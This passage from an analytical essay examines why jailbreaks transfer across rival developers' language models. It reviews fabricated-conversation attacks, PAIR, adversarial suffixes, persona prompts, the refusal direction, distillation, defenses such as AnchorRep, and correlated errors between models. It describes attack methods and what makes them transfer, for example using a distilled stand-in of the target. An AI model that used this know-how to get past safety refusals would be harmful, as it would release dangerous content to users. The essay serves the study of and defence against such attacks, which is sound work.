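| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 28 (70%) | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 7 (17.5%) | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 6 (15%) | 2 |

The 70% success rate on GPT-5 is striking because optimized suffixes had succeeded on it less than 2% of the time in the prompt-injection tests of June 2026, although the tasks and judges were different. But GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share training data or methods, so Gemini 3 Flash is the better test of transfer between rivals. The rate was just as high on that model. Most of the conversations failed on the two Claude models, though a few drew complete harmful guides from each.

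The percentages are less certain because the judge, gpt-oss-120b, was also the model that the search had attacked, and no people checked its scores. The search had selected conversations that this judge scored highly, so it may have favored answers that the judge rated as more harmful than they were. Because the same judge scored every model's answers, the gap between Claude and the others is more reliable than the rates themselves.

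The closed models also had no baseline. On gpt-oss-120b, the benchmark's plain requests never scored 4 or more. But when Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues sent only the final message of each attack, which the search had reworded, 48% scored 4 or more. Putting the whole conversation into a single message raised the rate to 72%, and presenting it as separate turns raised it to 90%. The wording of the last message therefore accounts for about half of the success on the source model. It might also account for much of the success on GPT-5 and Gemini, in which case the fabricated history would matter less than the attack's design suggests. The comparison also favors separate turns, because the search selected its attacks in that format.

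Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues ran separate searches on three other open models and replayed the successful conversations on each of the others. The table gives the percentage that scored 4 or more.

| Source | On Qwen3 8B | On gpt-oss-20b | On Llama 3.1 70B | On gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | – | 16 | 64 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82 | – | 70 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 8 | – | 6 |
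| gpt-oss-120b | 70 | 72 | 46 | – |

Conversations from OpenAI's models worked on Alibaba's and Meta's models 46 to 82% of the time, while conversations from those models worked on OpenAI's at most 16% of the time. The same asymmetry appeared in the prompt-injection competitions, where attacks that defeated a robust model usually worked on weaker ones. The high rates for Qwen3 8B partly reflect its weak refusal training, since it gave a harmful answer to about a third of the plain requests.

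Searching for new conversations succeeded much more often than replaying old ones. With up to 100 attempts per request, the search succeeded on 90% of requests to gpt-oss-120b and on all requests to the other three models. This type of attack worked on every model tested, though a given conversation might work on one developer's model and fail on another's.

### Published prompts and new ones

The distinction between a technique and its wording matters more as companies learn about attacks. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on their resistance to fixed jailbreak prompts and to PAIR, in which another language model writes a prompt, then uses the target's reply to write another.

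| Model | Fixed prompts | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 99.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 5 |

The fixed prompts almost always failed against all the newer models in the table, but Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 resisted few of the prompts that PAIR wrote for them. Testing only the fixed prompts would therefore overstate how resistant these two models are. PAIR writes new text for each target, so its successes count as recurrence. The fixed prompts may have failed only because developers had trained their models on them.

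Readable prompts therefore support the first premise of the argument from transfer more strongly than suffixes do, especially where researchers used identical text. The same poems worked on most companies' models, and the same fabricated conversations worked on models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba. But the premise holds better for some developers than for others. Qwen3.5-27B and Claude 4.5 resisted PAIR almost as well as they resisted the fixed prompts, and the conversations that got harmful answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash 70% of the time mostly failed on Claude.

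## Why one attack works on separately built models

The third premise of the argument from transfer is that the attacks work through something the shared training recipe produces. This combines the claim that the recipe makes each model breakable with the claim that it makes separately built models break on the same text. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because each model could break on different text.

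### Transfer before chat models

Researchers knew about transfer long before chat models existed. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that changes too small for a person to see could make a network mislabel an image. The same altered images often fooled networks with other designs. They also fooled networks trained on a separate half of the training images, though considerably less often.

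*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposes that images contain faint patterns that help predict the correct label but that a tiny alteration can reverse. To show that these patterns carry real information, the researchers altered images of dogs, for example, until a network labeled them as cats. They then trained a new network on such images with the label "cat". The images still looked like dogs to people, but the new network could recognize cats in ordinary photographs, so it must have learned about cats from alterations that people can't see. Networks trained on similar images tend to learn the same faint patterns, so an attack that reverses those patterns can fool all of these networks.

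None of these networks had learned to chat or to refuse, so attacks can transfer without the training that produces chat models. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to the data and to training that rewards any pattern that improves predictions. Their account fits optimized suffixes, which look meaningless to people, better than persona prompts in plain English.

### Why refusal fails in each model

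Bisconti and colleagues explained the success of verse by two causes taken from *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023), Wei and colleagues' standard account of why a single chat model can be jailbroken. The first is competing objectives, which an attacker can exploit by writing a prompt that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer. The second is mismatched generalization, which means that pretraining covers far more languages, codes and styles than refusal training does.

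Wei and colleagues designed attacks around these two ideas and tried them on early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. At least one attack worked for nearly every harmful request. They argued that making models larger wouldn't solve the problem and that safety training would have to become as sophisticated as the abilities it is meant to control.

The two causes have different implications for the dispute over paradigm and practice. Any company that trains one network to be both helpful and harmless creates competing objectives, although it can decide which takes priority. Gaps in coverage also arise from the training method, but a company can narrow them by adding more kinds of requests to its refusal training. Neither cause explains why a particular text would break two models. Two companies' gaps, for example, could be in different places.

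### Measuring how alike two models are

The most direct attempt to explain shared failures is the study by Angell and colleagues, whose hypothesis is that an attack carries over when two models represent text in similar ways. To test it, they needed a measure of similarity for networks of different sizes, whose internal numbers can't be compared directly. They gave each model the same 10,000 or so harmless prompts and recorded its internal activity at the end of each prompt, at a layer in the middle of the network or later. For each prompt, they then found the 100 other prompts with the closest activity. The similarity of models $A$ and $B$ is the average overlap between these sets of neighbors:

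$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathcal{N}_A(i)\cap\mathcal{N}_B(i)|}{k},$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts, $k$ is 100, and $\mathcal{N}_A(i)$ is the set of neighbors of prompt $i$ in model $A$. If both models place the same 30 prompts among the 100 nearest to a question about baking bread, that question contributes 0.3. Two models that arranged the prompts at random would score about 0.01.

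Angell and colleagues tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 existing jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which made about 10,300 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model, about two million in all. The repetition was necessary because a model's answers to the same prompt varied so much. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten answers ranged from the lowest possible harm score to the highest.

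To score transfer between two models, the researchers measured how well an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. They found that transfer depended on the attack's strength on the source model and the similarity of the two models. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the correlation with similarity as loose. Some dissimilar pairs had high transfer, but no very similar pair had low transfer. The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs.

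Models in the same family were more similar than models in different families. Angell noted that models in a family may share training data, or one may have learned from another's outputs. Either could increase both similarity and transfer, so a correlation across all pairs might mainly reflect whether the two models belong to the same family. The argument from transfer concerns models from different families. When Wertheizer and colleagues tested optimized suffixes on such pairs, transfer tended to fall as similarity rose. The correlation between similarity and transfer was −0.34 between families, compared with +0.91 within them. Three other measures of similarity also gave negative correlations between families, from −0.30 to −0.69.

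The two studies aren't directly comparable because Wertheizer and colleagues measured similarity on harmful prompts and tested only suffix attacks, while most of the 33 methods in the other study produce readable text. Still, the negative correlations seriously weaken any claim that similarity alone predicts which rivals' models will be vulnerable to the same attacks.

An audience member at Angell's talk raised another difficulty. A Llama model just before refusal training and the same model just after it would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way, yet only the later one would refuse harmful requests. High similarity on harmless prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that two models share the same weaknesses. Angell accepted the example but replied that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so a correlation found with them is a stronger result.

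### Making one model resemble another

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more similar through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They used three pairs, each with a student and a larger teacher from a different model family. In one pair, Qwen 2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B. The teachers supplied only answers to harmless prompts. The training data also included refusals written by the student itself, because fine-tuning on the teacher's answers alone would have destroyed the student's ability to refuse.

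The similarity between the Gemma and Qwen models rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the similarity within each of the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, since the researchers had rarely seen a similarity above 0.5 between any two models. In a control experiment, distilling one Llama model into a smaller one hardly changed their similarity, perhaps because they were already about as similar as models of their sizes can be.

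The researchers then measured transfer from student to teacher as

$$\text{transfer}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|S_\tau|}\sum_{a \in S_\tau} \text{success of attack } a \text{ on the teacher},$$

where $S_\tau$ is the set of attacks with an average score of at least $\tau$ on the student. They used thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. With the existing collection of jailbreaks, transfer rose during distillation in all three pairs and at every threshold. The increase was small for the smaller models and larger for the Gemma and Qwen pair.

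Distillation changes only the student, so each existing jailbreak works on the teacher exactly as well as before. The average transfer rate can rise only because different attacks now count as strong on the student. Suppose that 100 attacks initially work on the student and 30 of them also work on the teacher, a transfer rate of 30%. If distillation makes the student resist 40 attacks that never worked on the teacher, the rate rises to 30 out of 60, or 50%.

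One well-known persona jailbreak asks the model to play an amoral chatbot that Niccolò Machiavelli has invented for a story. The prompt was very effective on Qwen 2.5 7B but weak on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse this jailbreak too. Angell considers this more interesting than the rise in transfer, because Qwen acquired a safety property without any training aimed at it. The result supports the idea that models with similar representations have similar weaknesses, but it also means that making their representations more similar can remove a weakness as well as copy one.

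Angell and colleagues also searched for new suffixes on each student, before and after distillation. This is a stronger test because the attacks could change. In every pair, the suffixes found after distillation worked on the teacher more often than those found before. The gain was slight for the smallest models, but transfer rose by about half in another pair and by even more for the largest models. An attacker who can't see a model's weights might benefit from a stand-in trained on its ordinary answers. Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, may have been such a stand-in for GPT-3.5 in 2023.

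The experiment leaves other explanations open. A questioner at the talk suggested that the student might have learned the teacher's robustness, or that any extra fine-tuning might have had the same effect. Angell replied that there wasn't enough evidence to distinguish these possibilities. Training the same student on a third model's harmless answers could help. If its suffixes then transferred to the original teacher just as well, similarity to that teacher couldn't be the explanation. The experiment also covered only three pairs, one training setup, and one kind of new attack.

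### Personas and ciphers

Shared representations should help some attacks more than others. A persona prompt in ordinary English uses concepts that every large language model learns, such as fiction, authority and permission. A cipher attack disguises the request by changing its letters, so it works only if the particular model can decode the text and doesn't then refuse. Angell and colleagues found that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers, as their hypothesis predicts. Angell said in the talk that suffixes also transferred less than early reports had suggested.

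The category of persona-style attacks is broad here and includes prompts that another language model has rewritten to appeal to an expert's authority or an educational purpose, even if they don't give the target a character to play. These attacks were also the most successful overall, so some of their advantage may come from strength alone. A strong attack tends to work on many models even if the models' representations have little in common.

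Some ciphers may also have failed only because a model couldn't decode them, which is likely since the study included models with as few as 500 million parameters. Results for persona prompts also depend on the character. The Machiavelli prompt worked extremely well on only three to six of the 20 models and poorly on the rest, although all of them could read it.

### The refusal direction

Suffixes are easier to study inside a network, because researchers can compare the same request with and without one. Much of this work relies on the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). It is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and its average activity on harmless ones:

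$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Adding this direction to a model's activity makes it refuse harmless requests, while subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied two Llama models, a Qwen model and Vicuna. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, so they had 10,000 suffixes per model. For each combination of request and suffix, they calculated the "suffix push",

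$$\langle a_{\text{request}}, v\rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}}, v\rangle,$$

which is how far the suffix moves the model's activity away from refusal. A strong push was the main characteristic of the suffixes that transferred, whether to other requests or to other models. Requests that lay less far along the refusal direction to begin with were also easier to break. Movement in other directions mattered less, and how much it mattered depended on the model.

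The subject of a request had little effect on whether a suffix worked. On all four models, a suffix was slightly more likely to work on requests similar in meaning to the one it came from, but similarity of meaning explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were found for but worked on others. Wertheizer and colleagues saw the same thing on Mistral 7B, where suffixes found for one request worked on 51.3% of unrelated requests, with little variation by subject. A suffix seems to act on refusal in general much more than on how the model treats a particular topic.

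*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports that a direction extracted from one type of jailbreak can be used to make quite different types less effective, which suggests that they may share a mechanism. Successful jailbreaks also noticeably weakened the model's internal signal that a prompt is harmful. Angell, however, suspects that several vulnerabilities are involved, which would explain why nobody has found a single mechanism. Angell accepts that suffixes suppress the refusal direction but thinks persona prompts work in a more complicated way, by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. Both views could be partly right if different attacks start in different ways but all end up weakening the same signal.

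The refusal direction helps explain how the recipe makes models vulnerable. If refusal depends heavily on one direction in a network's activity, an attacker only has to find text that moves the activity the other way. But each model's direction is defined by its own internal numbers, so this doesn't explain why the same successful suffix pushes against refusal in both Llama and Qwen.

An attack built on one model often fails on another. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from a Llama model, which was harder to break, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. Similarity between the two models can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin et al., 2025) attributes the limited transfer of optimized text to overfitting on the source model. On this account, a suffix transfers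 only to the extent that it uses something the models have in common.

One possible common element is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and can interfere. A nonsense string might then disturb the refusal direction by activating a concept that overlaps with it. Angell considers this plausible for suffixes but doubts that it explains personas. Superposition would explain transfer only if different networks had similar overlaps.

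### Pushing representations apart

If similar representations cause transfer, then making a model's representations less like those of other models should protect it. Wertheizer and colleagues based their defense, AnchorRep, on this principle, and after brief training almost none of the suffixes from other models worked. During training, a penalty pushes the defended model's representations of harmful requests away from those of a second, fixed model, called the anchor. Other loss terms draw harmful requests toward the refusal direction and keep the model's behavior on harmless prompts close to the original.

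The researchers varied only the strength of the penalty on Mistral 7B. In the table, similarity runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same structure). The last row shows the change in how often the model refused harmless requests that look risky.

| Strength of the penalty | 0 | 0.18 | 0.7 (chosen) | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the anchor on harmful requests | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
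| Suffixes from other models that worked (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Change in wrongful refusals (percentage points) | +32.4 | +76.4 | +4.1 | +49.0 |

Transfer was almost zero at every penalty strength, including with no penalty, where similarity to the anchor was about twice as high as in the chosen version. The other training terms were enough to stop the suffixes, so the experiment doesn't show that similarity was responsible for the transfer. At the right strength, the penalty did keep the model from refusing far too many harmless requests, which is valuable in a defense. Other defenses that Wertheizer and colleagues tested also reduced transfer to Llama 3 to about 1% or less, some by making the model refuse more or by damaging its ordinary answers.

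The defended models also failed in an unusual way. On some harmful prompts, they wrote fluent answers with nothing usable in them, such as a description of an invented device. Wertheizer and colleagues call this "hollow compliance". They checked the apparent jailbreaks by hand and didn't count such answers as successes, so some of the measured protection comes from useless answers rather than refusals.

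### Images that break only one model

The strongest evidence that a shared recipe is not enough by itself for attacks to transfer comes from models that accept images as well as text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) tested more than 40 of these models, using a computer search to find images that made a model answer harmful requests. The images worked on the models used in the search but had little or no effect on others, even when the models shared a language model or an image-processing component. Partial transfer occurred only between nearly identical models, such as two versions saved at different points in the same training run.

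These models were built in much the same way. The search could find an image to break each model it attacked, but an image that broke one model didn't transfer to the others. Building two models similarly is evidently not enough to make them fail on the same input.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that whether an attack transfers depends on which part of the model's processing it targets. Attacks on the input, such as text, can transfer because different models receive the same input, whereas attacks on a model's internal representation transfer only if the two models' representations line up closely.

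They demonstrate this with a simplified network that computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the representation of input $x$ and $w$ converts it into an output. A second network rotates the representation by a matrix $Q$ and adjusts $w$ to compensate, so its output is the same for every input. Any change to $x$ therefore changes both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds a change $\delta$ directly to the representation, the first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$.

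For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on the first network has an average effect of zero on the second. The typical size of the effect, as a fraction of the effect on the first network, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions, the internal width of Llama 3 8B, this is only about 1.2%, and the change pushes the output the wrong way half the time.

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Alterations to the images worked almost as well on classifiers that hadn't been used to find them as on those that had, while alterations to the classifiers' internal activity mostly failed to transfer. On language models, they searched for 80 vectors to insert into the network in front of the request. These vectors often jailbroke the model they were found on but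 seldom affected other models of the same width, except where the two models' representations matched closely.

They also searched for text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others from the same collection, without any images. Entering an attack as text makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it. The same suffix could work anywhere from 0 to 100% of the time, depending on the target model. Transfer was stronger between models built on the same family of language model.

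An image is an input, but here it is also treated as an attack on the representation. The explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the study, is that text reaches a model as discrete symbols, while each vision-language model learns its own way of converting an image into internal activity. Two models may therefore turn the same image into quite different signals. This interpretation of the failures is reasonable, and it correctly predicts that text attacks will transfer between models when image attacks don't.

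This proposal is compatible with the account of Angell and colleagues, who attribute the transfer of text attacks to similar representations. A rotation doesn't change the distance between any two points, so every prompt keeps the same neighbors, and the two simplified networks would have a similarity of 1 by the measure based on neighbors. Attacks on the representation fail to transfer between them because the networks use different coordinates. Attacks on the input do transfer, because both networks organize inputs in the same way and use them to the same effect.

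The example raises a harder question for the account based on representations. Two networks that always give the same output for the same input are vulnerable to the same input attacks, however they work inside. Similar representations may therefore be a sign of similar behavior, which could be what matters for transfer. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compare models by behavior and use results from models already tested to predict how easily another will break. They report that defenses can also carry over between models.

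### Recipe, data or language?

Even if similar representations cause transfer, they support the third premise only if the similarity comes from the training recipe. It might come from the data instead, since the companies all train on large amounts of web text. Or, as the Platonic representation hypothesis suggests, it might come from language and the world it describes, whatever the recipe.

All 20 models in the study by Angell and colleagues are text-only transformers, the standard design for language models, and all have had safety training. The study's correlations therefore can't show how a different design or training would affect transfer.

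Some evidence suggests that similar training data helps attacks transfer. The altered images in the 2013 experiments worked less well on networks trained on a separate half of the images, so sharing the same examples mattered, but similar examples were enough for some transfer. Wertheizer and colleagues also cite research in which overlapping training data increased both transfer and the similarity of the models' representations. If similar data is the main cause, two companies could build their models in quite different ways and still leave them vulnerable to the same attacks.

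Later training also changes representations, so data and language can't be the whole explanation. Distillation raised the similarity of Qwen and Gemma by half without new pretraining, and AnchorRep reduced similarity on harmful requests after 15 to 30 minutes of training on a single graphics processor. Both methods fit within the current paradigm, so developers have some control over how closely their models resemble others.

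A model's weaknesses can survive fine-tuning. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models fine-tuned from the same original. Simple classifiers used only the original's internal activity to predict which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned model left out of their training. Their accuracy was about 75% or higher in the middle and later layers. The original in this test, Llama 2 7B Chat, had already been trained to refuse, so the signals could come from its pretraining, its refusal training or both.

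The evidence fits best if transfer requires two conditions. Models must interpret an attack in similar ways, which probably comes largely from learning to predict similar text. Their refusals must also depend on something the attack can weaken, and this comes from adding refusal to a network that already has broad abilities. The third premise is better supported for the second condition than for the first. Teaching refusal from the start of pretraining might produce a model that understood the same prompts but whose refusals were harder to bypass, though none of these experiments included such a model.

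The experiments that change representations directly also use only open models, because researchers need access to the weights. The largest model in the distillation experiments has 27 billion parameters, and the largest that Wertheizer and colleagues defended has 14 billion. Researchers don't know whether the same relationships hold between rival companies' leading closed models. The companies could find out without showing one another their weights, because the measure based on neighbors requires only a list of which harmless prompts each model places close together.

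## Are rival developers independent cases?

The second premise of the argument from transfer is that the developers are independent enough that a failure shared by their models needs a common cause to explain it. Rival companies keep their weights and filters secret from one another, but they learn from many of the same sources, and some learn from one another's models. If the overlap is large, a jailbreak that works on four companies' models is closer to one independent observation than to four.

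### What rivals have in common

The largest overlap is in pretraining text. OpenAI lists Common Crawl among its sources for GPT-6 Astra, and the developers of open models rely on it too. Companies filter Common Crawl's pages differently and add their own material, so their datasets are not identical.

Safety methods spread through published papers, and refusal examples spread through public datasets. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used three such datasets to train small models to refuse, then assembled a substitute training set from five others, including ones from NVIDIA and Anthropic. Any developer can download these datasets. Makers of closed models seldom say which refusal examples they use, so outsiders can't measure how many they share.

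Staff also carry methods from one company to another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, joined Anthropic in 2024.

Companies also share outside testers. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and Gray Swan's competition had the same participants attack models from nine developers. When testers report an attack to every company, all of them can defend against it, but an attack that the testers never think of may keep working on every company's models.

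### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation creates a more direct link. In 2023, Zou and colleagues developed many of their suffixes on Vicuna, which had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT. Researchers already knew that attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues therefore suggested that Vicuna's training explained why the suffixes worked so well on GPT models. If so, they had in effect developed the attack on a rough copy of its target, and its success is weaker evidence that attacks transfer between unrelated companies' models.

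Their own results only partly support this explanation. The better suffix made using only Vicuna worked far more often on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 1, as we would expect if ancestry matters. But it worked almost as often on Google's PaLM 2, which had no known link to Vicuna, though PaLM 2 had more chances to give a harmful answer.

Zou and colleagues proposed a better test, making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether suffixes from each copy work better on the original. They took a step toward it by searching for suffixes on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. These suffixes had the highest average success across a group of closed models, but an average can't show whether the gain was concentrated on Claude, as the explanation predicts, or whether these Llama models were a better source of attacks in general. Angell and colleagues later found stronger evidence that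 copying increases transfer. In their distillation experiment, suffixes worked better on a teacher model after the student had learned from the teacher's harmless answers.

Copying may now be common among leading developers. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies say this copying is the core of the companies' development strategy. They also say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' programming and customer-service dialogue.

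Chinese officials rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to the Associated Press report *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

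The American account has at least one weak point. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025. If distillation is common practice, as the commerce ministry says in its defense, then more developers have trained models on one another's outputs than the agencies allege, and the companies are no more independent.

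The alleged copying mostly targeted abilities such as reasoning, programming and writing, not refusals. It could still affect jailbreaks, because the student models in the experiment by Angell and colleagues also learned only from harmless answers.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect on a group of eight models. For each harmful request, they looked for the smallest set of attacks that together broke every model. The size of that set ranges from one, if a single attack breaks all eight models, to eight, if each model needs its own attack. Finding the true minimum is impractical, so they used a search that repeatedly looks for an attack that breaks as many as possible of the models not yet broken.

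Eight models from five developers initially needed 5.4 attacks on average. The average fell to 4.1 after all eight had trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on answers from Claude Opus. In a less varied group of five Qwen models and one Llama model, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

These drops could have occurred because the models acquired the same weaknesses, or because the extra training damaged their refusals and made each one easier to break. In a third group, of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while the models' average resistance to attack fell by 5.3%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the models' weaknesses increasingly overlap, but the two measures could fall at different rates even if the overlap stayed constant. Training each model on a different teacher's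 answers would help separate the two explanations.

### How alike are their mistakes?

Answers to ordinary test questions give a broader picture of how similar rivals' models are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

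In the first set, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2.2 percentage points after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Agreement rose more, by about 13.5 points, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Counting companies can therefore overstate the number of independent models, a problem that *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also describes.

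Some of the agreement between accurate models may come from faulty answer keys. When a key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same error. These false errors make up a larger share of the recorded errors when models make few real errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. Their measure is a refinement of

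$$\frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}},$$

where $c_{\text{observed}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{expected}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. On yes/no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the answers. If they actually agree on 91%, the measure is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement.

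More capable models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that later training contributes to it. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. Goel and colleagues also say that using a different network architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes more varied.

None of these questions involved an attack. The studies show that rival models are alike in general, but not how strongly their failures under attack correlate, because two models might share misconceptions about chemistry and still refuse different requests.

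Separate teams can also make the same mistakes because the same parts of a problem are hard for everyone. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat in which AI coding agents wrote 48 programs to that specification, again with many shared failures. Some jailbreaks may work on many models for the same reason. If a harmful request is hard to tell from a legitimate one, models from unrelated developers might all misjudge it, even if they were trained differently.

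### When four companies count as one

Statisticians have a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of repeated observations. If $n$ observations have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair has correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

With $m$ independent observations it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

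$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

If four developers' failures correlate at 0.8, the result is $4/3.4$, so the four count as about 1.2 independent cases.

| Correlation | Four developers | Eight developers | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven model families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 2.6. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative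 LLMs* (2026), five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones by a similar calculation.

The formula measures the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to how strongly a set of broken models supports one explanation over another. But shared choices weaken that support in a similar way. If the four companies in the earlier invented example made one common choice 80% of the time and chose independently otherwise, the ratio in favor of the paradigm would fall from 12.8 to about 1.9.

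The relevant $r$, however, is the correlation that copied outputs, common deadlines or the same gaps in testing would produce if the training paradigm were not at fault. Using the total correlation between rivals' failures would be a mistake. If the paradigm is at fault, it will make the companies' models fail together, and counting that correlation against the argument would assume that the argument is wrong. Nobody has measured the relevant $r$. Kohli's 0.39 can't simply replace it, because that figure includes every source of correlation and comes from a task without attacks. The 0.8 is likewise an illustration.

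### Is the overlap part of the paradigm?

A defender of the argument can reply that many of these shared inputs are part of the paradigm. If every developer that follows the recipe ends up with much the same data, a weakness caused by the data is a weakness of the recipe as companies use it in practice.

The reply is convincing for web text. Pretraining requires trillions of tokens, and no other source offers nearly as much varied writing. A new company using the recipe would almost certainly train on many of the same pages and inherit any weakness they cause. Similarly, Zou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that some transfer may be expected among models "trained on any similar sources".

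This is only partly right for refusal training, which requires examples of refusals but not any particular public dataset. If the same prompt jailbroke two models because their developers had trained on the same incomplete dataset, either developer could fix the problem by writing more examples.

A model trained on a rival's outputs is not an independent case. If a weakness passes from Claude to such a model, the two failures have one origin, which might be a mistake that only Anthropic made. A company can avoid this copying by pretraining a network and teaching it to refuse without using a rival's answers, as the first developers of chat models had to. But even a company that never queries a rival's model will train on some of its writing, because the web now contains many pages written by chat models.

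Under-testing is also not part of the paradigm, however common it is among developers, because a more patient company could use the same recipe and test more. The same is true of blind spots that come from hiring the same people or testers.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

Testing more companies doesn't separate these influences. A better test compares developers, or models built for the purpose, that differ in a single ingredient.

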